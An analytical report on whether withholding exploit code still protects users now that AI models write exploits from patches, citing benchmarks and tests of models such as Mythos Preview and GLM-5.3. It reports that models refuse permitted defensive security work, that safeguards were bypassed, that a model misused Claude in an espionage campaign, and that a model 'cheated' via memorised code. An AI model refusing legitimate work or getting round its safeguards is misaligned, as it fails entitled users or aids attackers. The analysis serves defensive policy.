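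WannaCry, a worm that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, is a stronger case for withholding. It used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had built in secret before Microsoft patched the flaw in 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the exploit 31 days after the patch, and the worm followed 28 days later. Xiao and colleagues cite the total of 59 days as an example of how long attackers used to need, but the people behind WannaCry didn't spend that time working out the flaw from the patch. They attacked only after a very capable organisation's exploit had been published. Without the leak, they might eventually have written their own, but many more machines would have had the patch by then.

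### How long attackers took without help

Withholding code delays misuse only until someone else publishes an exploit or an attacker builds one privately. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) provides the best baseline for how often and how soon exploits are published. It covers 75,807 flaws over six years, of which only 4.1% had a public exploit within a year. When an exploit did appear, the median wait was two days but the mean was 91, so the slower half must have taken about six months on average. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, also found that most exploits come out within a week of the patch.

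For most flaws, nobody else was going to publish an exploit, so a researcher who withheld one could keep it from the public indefinitely, but if the flaw was one of the few that other people cared about, someone else might publish an exploit two days later.

Private exploits are harder to time. Citing Mandiant's analysis *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), Xiao and colleagues report that 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. The analysis may not support that figure. According to HSToday, which reprinted the text, Mandiant studied 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019. Attackers exploited most of them before a patch existed, and more than a quarter within a month after the patch. If that quarter is a share of all 60 flaws, at least 16 were exploited within a month after the patch and at least 31 before it, so at most 13 took longer than a month. The 16 would then be the number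 exploited within a month, the reverse of what Xiao and colleagues report. If the quarter is a share of the 25 N-days only, the two accounts agree.

Mandiant's figures for 2023 are clearer. Attackers used 12% of that year's N-days within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, according to CPO Magazine, and nearly all within six months. These are times to the first known attack, so they include any period when an attacker had a finished exploit but no reason to use it. The figures also include flaws for which someone had published exploit code. Building an exploit could have taken much less time than the figures suggest. Xiao and colleagues mention one case, a 2023 flaw in Citrix's networking products, where a public exploit appeared after about two weeks.

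Mandiant found no consistent link between the date of a public exploit and the timing of attacks. This can be compatible with Kenna's findings, because a first attack needs only one capable attacker, who may not need a public exploit. Kenna's ratios cover all the attacks that follow, most of them probably from people with less skill or patience.

### An early warning in 2008

Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues built a system that automatically generated exploits from patches, fifteen years before language models could attempt the task. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), they tested it on five Microsoft programs and succeeded on all five, usually within a few minutes and once in under 30 seconds. They knew of no public exploit for three of the flaws. By comparison, Windows Update took about 24 hours to reach 80% of the machines that would check for a patch. The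 team concluded that anyone who has received a patch should be assumed to have an exploit, and proposed distributing patches in encrypted form and releasing the key once everyone had a copy.

The results were narrower than that conclusion. The team counted any input that made a program behave unsafely as an exploit, so some of its successes were closer to PoCs. One froze the machine. Three others at first only crashed a program, and taking control required repeated attacks. The system also handled only flaws that the maker had fixed by adding a check on the program's input, and none of its three techniques worked on all five programs. Dale Peterson's *Automatic Patch Based Exploit Generation* (2008) objected that finding the right input is only part of developing an exploit, and judged a tool for other kinds of flaw to be "still quite far away".

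Ollmann (2008) was calm for a different reason. In a post that borrowed the paper's title, *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, he argued that criminals didn't need automatic generation because skilled people already wrote reliable exploits fast enough. As evidence, he described black-market prices, which were high for exploits that appeared within hours of a patch and lowest for those that appeared a day or two later. If that was typical, well-funded attackers were never a month behind the patch, whatever the average delays were.

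Ollmann expected automation to change little, and Mandiant's 2023 figures suggest he was right for a long time. If a tool like Brumley's had come into wide use, few N-days would still have taken more than a month to come under attack. Brumley's 2008 system removed the need for skill only for a small class of flaws, and exploiting the rest still took an expert.

### Who had to wait, and for how long

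Withholding an exploit did little to stop intelligence agencies or criminals who could buy a new one. It held back people who attacked in bulk with other people's code. Under Premise 1 of the argument, these attackers could not write the code themselves, but the record can't confirm that. Sensors log attacks but not the attacker's skill, so an expert who used Metasploit to save a week looks the same as a beginner who had no alternative.

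Withholding exploits helped most where users patched quickly. Kenna Security found that firms fixed half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products within about 22 days, but took about 900 days to do the same for Linux and SAP software. In the exponential model from the previous section, holding attackers back for 30 days removes about 61% of the exposure in the first case and 2% in the second. Kenna's data mostly support the model's assumption of steady attacks. Although 17% of attacked flaws were attacked on the first day that a signature was in use, that day accounted for less than 0.2% of all attack activity. The assumption fails for worms like Slammer, which can reach most vulnerable machines within minutes.

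When attackers wanted to exploit a flaw, withholding the code typically delayed bulk attacks by a few days to a few months. That was long enough to protect many users of quickly patched software, but it made little difference for the systems that were patched most slowly.

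## Tests of whether AI can write the missing exploit

Premise 2 of the argument is that AI can write the withheld code from what is still published. For a software flaw, the published material is usually the advisory's description, the patch and the program itself. Researchers have tested this premise many times since 2024 and found success rates from 3% to 100%. The rates vary mostly because the tests differed in how strong the model was, how much information the researchers gave it, and whether they counted a crash as success or required an exploit.

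### The first tests

In 2024 Fang and colleagues tested whether an AI agent based on GPT-4 could exploit 15 known flaws. It exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had the public description of each flaw, but only one (7%) when it didn't. The first result matters more to a publisher deciding what to leave out, because it means that an advisory without any code was enough for the agent to attack most of these flaws. Without the description, the agent had to discover the flaw before it could exploit it, so the second result shows what publishers might achieve by hiding a flaw's existence rather than withholding only the exploit.

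The result also depended on using the best model available at the time. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) reports that all eight open-source models Fang's team tried failed on every flaw.

Keeley's Erlang exploit came a year later, from a model that had the patch and a security professional directing it. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger, fully automatic test. CVE-GENIE, the system tested, uses several AI agents to gather the public information about a flaw, set up the vulnerable program, write an exploit and check that it works. It reproduced 428 of 841 flaws (51%), at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. For comparison, the paper cites an earlier project in which security experts spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 flaws,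 or about ten hours each.

The 51% overstates what the system could do when nobody had published any code. If an advisory already contained a proof of concept, the agents reused it, and Ullah and colleagues counted some crashes as exploits. But the system also failed at setting up vulnerable programs, which an attacker might not need to do because the target is already running. In a pilot with 60 flaws, the best model for this step set up only 32 of the programs, and the system then wrote valid exploits for 16 of those.

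Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, found agents much weaker. They tested three agents on 80 flaws in web applications. The agents did reasonably well on flaws in simple libraries but consistently failed on services made of several connected parts. When the agents had incomplete login information, their performance fell by more than a third. The obstacle is sometimes access rather than programming, since coding skill can't reveal a password. Liu and colleagues also saw agents run exploit code without triggering the flaw, because the set-up or the login was wrong. Such failures count against premise 4, that attackers lack nothing else that matters, more than against premise 2.

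### Telling the model more or less

Measuring how much an omission hinders an attacker requires giving the same model different amounts of information about the same flaws. Missing details did hamper people. Ullah and colleagues cite a finding that gaps in a flaw's public record can lower the chance of reproducing it by up to 44%.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for AI. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, built from 1,507 flaws in 188 open-source projects. The model has to produce a PoC, an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one. It doesn't have to write an exploit. The tasks come in four levels, each adding to the one before. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, at all four levels. The percentages below are as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, an article about a later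 model, and the counts are calculated from them.

| Level | What the model has | Flaws it could crash | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program's source code | 52 | 3.45% |
| 1 | Also a text description of the flaw | 141 | 9.36% |
| 2 | Also a record of where the program crashed | 197 | 13.07% |
| 3 | Also the patch and the repaired source code | 258 | 17.12% |

The model succeeded 258 times when it had the source code, the description, the crash record and the patch. Hiding the patch and the crash record would have cut its successes by 45%, to 141. Hiding the description too, leaving only the source code, would have cut them by 80%.

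Publishers can rarely hide the patch or the advisory's description of the flaw for long, because users need both, but they can withhold the PoC. With public PoCs, anyone could have crashed all 1,507 programs in the table. Without them, GPT-4.1 failed on 83% of the programs, even when it had the patch. In early 2025, withholding an input that only crashes a program was still a serious obstacle for someone relying on this model.

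Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 85.3% at level 1, where the model gets only the source code and a description of the flaw. Its predecessors GLM-4.7, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 had scored 23.5%, 43.2% and 68.7%, according to noze. Some of the rise since GPT-4.1 comes from longer runs, because Wang and colleagues stopped GPT-4.1 after 100 steps, while Ding and Wu gave GLM-5.3 up to four hours per flaw. Even so, an attacker with only the source code and description now fails on about one flaw in seven, compared with nine in ten using GPT-4.1. Hiding the patch can therefore provide only limited protection, since adding the patch and the crash record could raise GLM-5.3's score by at most 15 percentage points.

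Ding and Wu doubt that CyberGym scores are as reliable as they seem. A crash that disappears in the repaired version shows that the model hit something that changed between the two versions, but this may not be the flaw in the task. Of GLM-5.3's 1,286 successes, they judged that 89 had hit another flaw, and they had too little evidence to judge ten more. Without those 99, the score falls from 85.3% to 78.8%. They also found contradictory materials in 338 of the 1,507 tasks (22%).

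The 78.8% figure is an estimate, because an AI model made nearly all the judgements that an input had hit another flaw, and nobody has validated them independently. There are also errors in the other direction, since another 20 inputs seem to have triggered the right flaw but failed the test because they crashed the repaired version too. The correction is small next to the rise from 9% to 85%, and an attacker may not care which flaw an input hits as long as users haven't installed the fix for it.

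In 110 of the faulty tasks, the description and the patch pointed to a different flaw from the one behind the recorded crash. GLM-5.3 triggered the intended flaw in at most 42 of these (38%), compared with up to 87% of the tasks where the description and patch matched the crash. The 110 tasks may have been harder in other ways, but the difference suggests that a wrong description lowers the model's success rate far more than a missing patch could. Publishers can't take advantage of this, because a false advisory would also mislead defenders.

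Models might also have recalled answers from their training data instead of working them out. To check, Wang and colleagues compared each model's scores on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11.9% on the older flaws and 12.5% on the newer ones. GPT-4.1 scored 9.7% and 5.6% respectively, a difference small enough to be chance.

Much smaller models can produce crashes too. García-Carrasco and colleagues tested twelve configurations of open-weight models that fit on a single graphics card, using ten CyberGym flaws chosen to mix easy and hard ones. Of 360 attempts at level 1, 211 ended in a valid crash, and even the smallest model succeeded in 14 of its 30. In almost every attempt they examined, including the failures, the model identified the right function and what was wrong with it. The models failed when they couldn't build an input that reached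 the flaw, which is what a withheld PoC would have supplied.

### From a crash to an exploit

CyberGym tests only whether a model can cause a crash. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same lead researcher, starts from the crash and requires a working exploit. The model has to run its own code on the target with rights it shouldn't have, and prove it by retrieving a secret. Of the benchmark's 898 flaws, 520 come from ordinary programs, 193 from the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system), and 185 from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs scripts in web pages.

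ExploitGym's design is close to ideal for measuring the effect of omissions, because researchers can withhold the triggering input, the description and the patch independently. But the published results cover only the default setup, in which the model gets the input and the description but not the patch. They show how often a model can write the exploit when someone has published only a proof of concept, but not how much each omission lowers success.

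Wang and colleagues gave each model two hours per flaw and switched off the targets' standard defences. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 of the 898 flaws (17%), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120 (13%) and GPT-5.4 for 54. None of the other four models wrote exploits for more than 15, and the open-weight GLM-5.1 did so for four. When the researchers repeated the successful attacks with the defences on, Mythos Preview's total fell to 45 and GPT-5.5's to 21. The tests date from May 2026, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally block such requests.

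The percentages are low partly because some of the flaws can crash a program but never give anyone control of it, and nobody knows how many of the 898 are like that. All the models together, including some six-hour runs, exploited 239 with the defences off, so Mythos Preview's 157 were at most two-thirds of the exploitable ones. Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits when the six-hour runs ended. Cost was a minor obstacle, since GPT-5.5's attempts averaged about $35 each, or roughly $260 per working exploit once the failures are included.

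Both leading models often took control through a flaw other than the one assigned. Mythos Preview did so on 69 targets and GPT-5.5 on 90. Usually the model had come across a more useful flaw nearby. Less often, it concluded that the assigned flaw was unexploitable and searched for another. Withholding an exploit for one flaw therefore achieves little if the model can find another way into the same program.

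A second benchmark, ExploitBench, shows more directly how large the gap between a crash and an exploit can be. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built it 18 years after Brumley's work on generating exploits from patches. It gives models the patches for 41 flaws in V8. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview regularly managed to run its own code, succeeding on 21 of the 41. Only one other model on the leaderboard ran its own code, for two flaws and with private tools. Peterson's 2008 objection that finding the right input is only part of developing an exploit still applied to nearly every model in May 2026.

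For one of the flaws, Mythos Preview wrote a more reliable exploit than any known public one. It used an approach that Lee and the author of a public exploit had once discussed and dismissed as too complex. A withheld exploit may therefore be worse than one the best models can write without seeing it.

### Starting from the patch

Xiao and colleagues' June 2026 study for Anthropic comes closest to the situation that worries publishers, where the fix is public but the PoC and exploit are not. The researchers gave six models 18 security patches for Firefox's script engine, plus the severity rating and the affected component's name. The models didn't get the advisory or the original bug report, and they had no internet access to look for a published exploit.

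The researchers also removed the maintainers' tests from the patches. Developers often publish a test with a fix to confirm that the flaw is gone, and that test can also serve as a PoC. ExploitGym's builders, for example, took the triggering inputs for some V8 flaws from tests published with the patches. Xiao and colleagues didn't run the models with the tests left in, so their results can't show how much withholding tests would help a project.

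They then tested the models on 21 patches for the Windows kernel. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models had to work from the compiled program, but this time they also had the public advisory. The flaws dated from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. Each lets someone who can already run programs on a machine gain full control of it, so an attacker would need another way in first.

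| Target | Model | Patches | Crashes | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox script engine | Mythos Preview | 18 | 14 | 8 |
| Firefox script engine | Opus 4.8 | 18 | 11 | 2 |
| Windows kernel | Mythos Preview | 21 | 18 | 8 |
| Windows kernel | Opus 4.8 | 21 | 15 | 0 |

Opus 4.8, the strongest public model in the study, produced nearly as many crashes as Mythos Preview but far fewer exploits. Counting only crashes would have made the two models in the table look almost equally dangerous. Two older models managed one Firefox exploit each, and only Mythos Preview exploited any of the Windows flaws.

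Models are also quickly getting better at causing crashes. Opus 4.5, an earlier public model, could crash Firefox's script engine for only two of the 18 patches. Mythos Preview was more capable and more consistent. In a further test with 50 attempts per flaw, it succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so on one.

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox crash in about 12 minutes and 13 of the 14 within 40 minutes. The first exploit took just under an hour, when the repaired version of Firefox would still have been 18 days from release. All eight exploits took roughly 12 hours. On Windows, all 18 crashes came within six hours and cost about $2,200 in total. The eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

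The lack of source code did surprisingly little to protect Windows. Mythos Preview triggered crashes with 86% of the Windows flaws and 78% of the Firefox ones, and exploited 38% and 44%, respectively. The two sets of flaws differ too much for a strict comparison, but a company can't count on keeping its source code secret to stop a model from reading its patches.

Microsoft's advisories also include its rating of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and it rated 14 of the 21 as less likely or unlikely. Mythos Preview produced a crash for 13 of those 14, and gained full control through one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. A crash alone doesn't prove a rating wrong, so only the one exploit clearly contradicts Microsoft's rating. Still, administrators who use these ratings to decide what can wait may be delaying patches for flaws that a model can already exploit.

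Xiao and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that one person can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and without special expertise. The model failed on more than half of the patches in both sets, the Firefox exploits took 12 hours, and the Windows ones cost nearly $16,000. Nobody without expertise took part. Specialists prepared the tools and the test machines, and the public models ran with their safeguards switched off. Mythos Preview was available only to selected organisations.

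The Firefox tests also used the script engine on its own. The full browser has further defences between that engine and the user's files, so the eight exploits would have been only the first stage of an attack on a real user.

### An open-weight model against a whole browser

Four months later, Ament and colleagues, of the research group Epoch AI, attacked the full browser with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Open-weight models trail the best closed models in cyber skills by four to seven months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The team targeted the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, and let the model use only what was public when each version came out. This included fixes that Mozilla had published but that the version did not yet contain.

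The model exploited all six versions. If a user opened the attacker's web page, the attacker could have read files on their computer without the user clicking anything or seeing a warning. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Firefox now ships updates every week, which leaves enough time for an attack at that speed.

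The six successes are not fully independent. Every attack on the most recent versions of Firefox combined a flaw from a published fix with a second, unpublished flaw, which it needed to get past the browser's other protections. Mozilla fixed the second flaw on 27 October after Ament and colleagues reported it, and they expect the fix to make later attacks harder. An attacker who had only the public patch could not have completed the attack on those versions. The result shows that the model could break Firefox, but it is weaker evidence that a patch alone gives attackers everything they need.

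The $1,000 also leaves out preparation, which brought the cost of the Firefox work to over $100,000, or about $17,000 per version. Ament and colleagues meant their set-up to resemble an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources, but such an attacker could not have paid for the preparation. A criminal group could, and would need to pay for it only once, so each new version of Firefox might then cost about $1,000.

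Similar attacks on Chrome all failed, although the team spent around $100,000 on them too. They caution that better instructions or a stronger model might have succeeded, and note that Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model that might be better at this work, was due within days. Still, they broke the other major browser every time with the same model and a similar budget, so whether AI can supply a missing exploit depends a great deal on the program under attack.

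Two weeks later, the security company Anyday Security reported much lower costs, with a median of $25.42 per exploit, in *"No Public PoC" Is Dead* (2026). The company says it gave GLM-5.3 the advisories and patches for hundreds of flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and Linux, and the model reached "at least a reproducible crash" on more than 200 of them. For 80% of the flaws that the model went on to exploit, the company found no public exploit that the model could have copied.

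Anyday Security offers the resulting PoCs to defenders it has verified, so it has a commercial interest in the claim that attackers can do the same. It doesn't give the exact number of flaws it tried or of working exploits, so its success rate can't be calculated. The $25 is hard to compare with Epoch's $1,000, because Anyday doesn't define a working exploit, whereas each of Epoch's attacks had to get through a whole browser and read a file. The 80% is also less striking than it sounds, because Householder and colleagues found that only about 4% of flaws had a public exploit within a year, so almost any collection of flaws will consist mostly of ones without public exploits. Still, the figure suggests that the model did more than copy.

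### What the failures are worth

None of these experiments compared attackers with and without the published exploit, so they don't directly measure the benefit of withholding it. Anthropic's results allow a rough estimate. Withholding a PoC would have delayed an attacker using Mythos Preview by at most 40 minutes on 13 of the 18 Firefox flaws. Withholding an exploit would have delayed the attacker by up to 12 hours on eight flaws, and on the other ten the model never produced a working exploit.

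Withholding an exploit protects users far more when AI fails to write it than when AI succeeds and attackers lose only hours. Suppose that, for the 21 Windows flaws in the earlier model of patching (τ = 10 days), withholding delays attackers by no more than a day for the eight that Mythos Preview exploited, and by 30 days for the 13 where it failed and an expert would have to do the work. Withholding all 21 exploits would then remove about 60% of the total exposure, compared with 95% when every exploit took an expert a month, and nearly all of that 60% would come from the 13 failures.

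This calculation overstates the benefit of withholding because it treats each flaw separately. A computer that has missed two months of Windows updates probably has most of the 21 flaws, and an attacker needs only one of the eight exploits to take control of it. Withholding exploits for the other 13 flaws doesn't stop that attacker. The same is true of Firefox, where 15 of the 18 patches belonged to a single release, so at least five of the eight exploits must have worked against anyone who hadn't installed it. If a model takes between 12 hours and two days to break every release, as in Epoch's tests, withholding removes only 5% to 18% of the exposure at τ = 10 days.

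Large programs like Windows and Firefox receive many security fixes at once, so a model that can't exploit most of the fixed flaws can still exploit one of them. If a small program has only one known flaw, and the model can't exploit it or find another, the attacker still has to wait for someone else's exploit.

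## Who can get this help from a model

Premise 3 of the argument is that people who can't write an exploit can get a model to write one. The tests of exploit writing provide little evidence for this, because specialists ran them with the safeguards off or with an open-weight model. An ordinary attacker has to find a model that is capable enough and doesn't refuse the request.

### The barriers around a commercial model

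People who use a commercial model reach it through the developer's servers, so the developer can control what they get. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and use separate programs to screen prompts and responses. They can also monitor accounts and ban people who misuse the model. Some requests go to a weaker model instead of being refused. In June 2026, according to PoweredByAI, Anthropic's Fable passed requests to the older Opus 4.8 when they triggered a safeguard.

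Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber loosen these controls for verified security professionals (Antipov, 2026, *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*). Approved users get fewer automatic refusals, though both companies still block plainly malicious work. OpenAI lets approved users look for flaws, analyse malware and check patches, but requires a higher level of approval for riskier work such as developing exploits. The level of approval depends on who the users are, where they work, what they do and how well they protect their accounts.

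Price is a weaker barrier. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested models on long simulated attacks on a company network. It estimates that one full-length attempt costs about $85 at list prices with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 for the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attempt may fail, but these prices would deter few people who expect to profit from an attack.

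NIST (2026), the US standards agency, acknowledges that safeguards can fail and that people can run a downloaded model without them. Monitoring, screening and bans all depend on the developer controlling access. Once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses that control because it can't recall the copies.

### Withholding the model instead of the exploit

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the general public, according to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026). Only organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing could use it, to secure important software. Anthropic published what the model could do but restricted access to it, just as a researcher may describe a flaw without releasing the code that exploits it. Withholding a model has a broader effect than withholding one exploit because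 it hinders attacks through every flaw that attackers would need the model to exploit.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain that Anthropic intended the delay as a temporary head start for defenders, because it expected other models to catch up soon. The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws, and by June Anthropic had extended access to hundreds of organisations in 15 countries.

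Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so three weeks later, according to a summary by Aesop Academy (2026). GPT-5.5 didn't help most attackers, because OpenAI, like Anthropic, controls access to its models. Mythos Preview's lead over open-weight models lasted until Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, nearly five months after Anthropic's announcement. Fasano and colleagues judged that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". Anthropic had an interest in that judgment, since it competes with Z.ai and had its own decision to defend, but Epoch AI's scores, described below, also place GLM-5.3 only slightly behind Mythos Preview.

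Five months is a long delay compared with what withholding an exploit usually achieves. If attackers needed a model as good as Mythos Preview to exploit a flaw patched on the day of the announcement, they would have had to wait about 143 days. In the earlier exponential model with τ = 144 days, that delay removes 63% of the exposure, while a 30-day delay removes about a fifth. A flaw patched in September gets no such protection, because GLM-5.3 was already available. The head start therefore helped only if defenders could find flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed by the end of August. Finding 10,000 flaws was only the first of these steps, and each published fix gave attackers another patch to study.

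### How far behind the open-weight models are

AISI measures the lag by finding an earlier closed model that performed about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. The narrower of its two kinds of test has 70 tasks that each require a particular skill, such as finding a flaw or working out what a compiled program does. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest need ten years in the field. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February.

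The broader test uses simulated networks. AISI estimates that its 32-step attack, which crosses about 20 machines, would take an expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. AISI considers this comparison weaker because it has few such networks and because a model with enough hacking skill may still stall if it can't sustain a long plan. The networks also have no defenders.

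Epoch AI's Cyber ECI is a single score drawn from a collection of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well models construct exploits. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157) and GPT-5.5 (162), while Mythos Preview scored 165. They caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Comparable closed models | Lag |
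|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate skills | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, combined score | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | GPT-5.4, March 2026, and GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The gap between open-weight and closed models may not have widened between the two studies. Epoch AI counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 had already been out for almost two months. Counting from its release in August, as AISI would, gives a lag of roughly four to six months. An attacker's disadvantage is smallest when a strong open-weight model comes out, then grows with each new closed model until the next open-weight release.

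The latest general comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), puts the lag lower. It found on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. These figures don't measure hacking specifically, so Kimi's lag on cyber tasks could be longer or shorter.

How much a lag of months limits an attacker depends on how quickly models are improving. AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises a study that rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. The length of task that the best models complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The open-weight GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the best closed models, so it could manage tasks about half as long.

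A larger budget for a run can matter more than the lag between open-weight and closed models. When researchers reran GPT-5.3-Codex's failed tasks with a larger budget, the length of task it could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. If open-weight models respond similarly, an attacker could make up for several months' lag by letting the model work longer. The attacker would still be behind someone who gave a closed model the same budget, but that doesn't matter if the open-weight model is good enough for the target.

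### What assessments of GLM-5.3 found

Fasano and colleagues report that an assessment published on 17 September 2026 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. This ranking matters for premise 3 because anyone can download the model. It doesn't show how close GLM-5.3 is to the best closed models. On Epoch AI's scale, the October leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 171, which was 11 points higher than GLM-5.3.

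The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out whole attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the 13 simulated attacks and completed three of them at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but GLM-5.3 never completed the other ten, so an attacker who relied on it for the whole job would usually have failed.

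Irregular also hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code memorized from training. A memorized copy of the original program can reveal what someone has changed. It would presumably help less with a real flaw, because the copy would contain that flaw too, so such tests may overstate how well the model finds flaws.

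Z.ai tried to limit misuse of GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model under controlled conditions, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor its work. Baptista and Chen report that critics doubt such protections can be enforced once people have downloaded the model. In Anthropic's simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

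Claude's safeguards may be less secure than that comparison suggests. According to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*, the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June, partly because of a report that people could bypass the models' safeguards. But if a closed model's safeguards fail, the developer can still repair them or close the user's account.

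Z.ai defended its release by arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, instead of depending on a few companies for access.

### What refusals cost defenders

Defenders, like attackers, often need to exploit flaws. A suspected flaw may be impossible to reach in practice, and Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, told reporters that it is hard to confirm the danger without trying to exploit it. An exploit also helps to check that a patch works. Antipov describes models refusing this work even when the researcher has the software owner's permission. Verified users also complain that models answer a request in full one day and refuse the same request another.

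The safeguards can also affect people who aren't studying attacks. The security researcher Matt Suiche complained that asking Fable to write secure code was enough to get a weaker model. An employee of a smartphone component maker told reporters that a model stopped work as soon as it detected a security task. Neither gave a refusal rate. Some researchers quoted in the same coverage hardly noticed the restrictions because they use AI only for preparation. Cisco Talos, a security research group, calls the burden on defenders a "safety penalty" and advises organisations to track how often their models refuse.

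Government restrictions can have the same effect on a larger scale. After the June export controls, dozens of security leaders warned that the US might be weakening its own defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

Some teams have responded by moving to open-weight models. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, thinks the restrictions push law-abiding specialists toward Chinese models such as GLM. Other teams prefer local models regardless of the restrictions, because an unpublished flaw can be worth millions of dollars and they don't want to send it to an outside company. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

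Restricting the best models gives a head start only to the defenders who get access. A defender who can't get verified and switches to GLM-5.3 has the same model as the criminals. Maintainers of small open-source projects are among the least likely to have an employer who can vouch for them, and many companies depend on their code.

### A novice, a criminal and a state team

A novice with a free account faces nearly all the barriers, including refusals, monitoring, and verification programmes meant to exclude people with no legitimate security work. The novice might occasionally get past them, but would then need to judge whether the answer was any good. If this is right, premise 3 is mostly false for this person.

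The same novice could try an open-weight model instead. A home computer can't run the strongest ones, but hosting companies rent access to them cheaply. The remaining obstacle is knowing how to direct the model and check its work. Irregular's staff designed the attacks that GLM-5.3 completed, and specialists prepared Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox. No novices took part in these tests, so we can't tell from them whether removing the refusals would be enough for one.

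A competent criminal with $1,000 has a much better chance. They can already set up a target program and tell a working exploit from a failed one, so the model only has to supply the missing part. At AISI's prices, $1,000 would pay for about 21 full-length attempts with GLM-5.2. At the rate Ament and colleagues reported for GLM-5.3, it would pay for one successful attack on Firefox, if someone else had paid for the preparation. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that privately run models could transform criminals' work because they help with many tasks at once, not just writing exploits.

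Premise 3 therefore holds for the competent criminal, but only with an open-weight model. The relevant tests of premise 2 for this person are those of GLM-5.3, which broke Firefox but failed against Chrome. Mythos Preview's results in April were a fairly good forecast of what criminals might have by the autumn. Likewise, the abilities of the best closed models in December 2026 will be a rough guide to what criminals will have by the middle of 2027, if open-weight models still lag by four to seven months.

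A state team can get whatever help it wants. It can run open-weight models on its own machines, adapt them and employ experts to direct them, and some states could train their own models. Commercial safeguards haven't reliably kept such teams out. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of the work in an espionage campaign, according to AgentLab. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes the campaign as the first large one conducted almost entirely by AI. Withholding code did little to stop state teams even before AI. A model mainly saves them labour, which may let them attack more targets.

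## Attacks made without published exploit code

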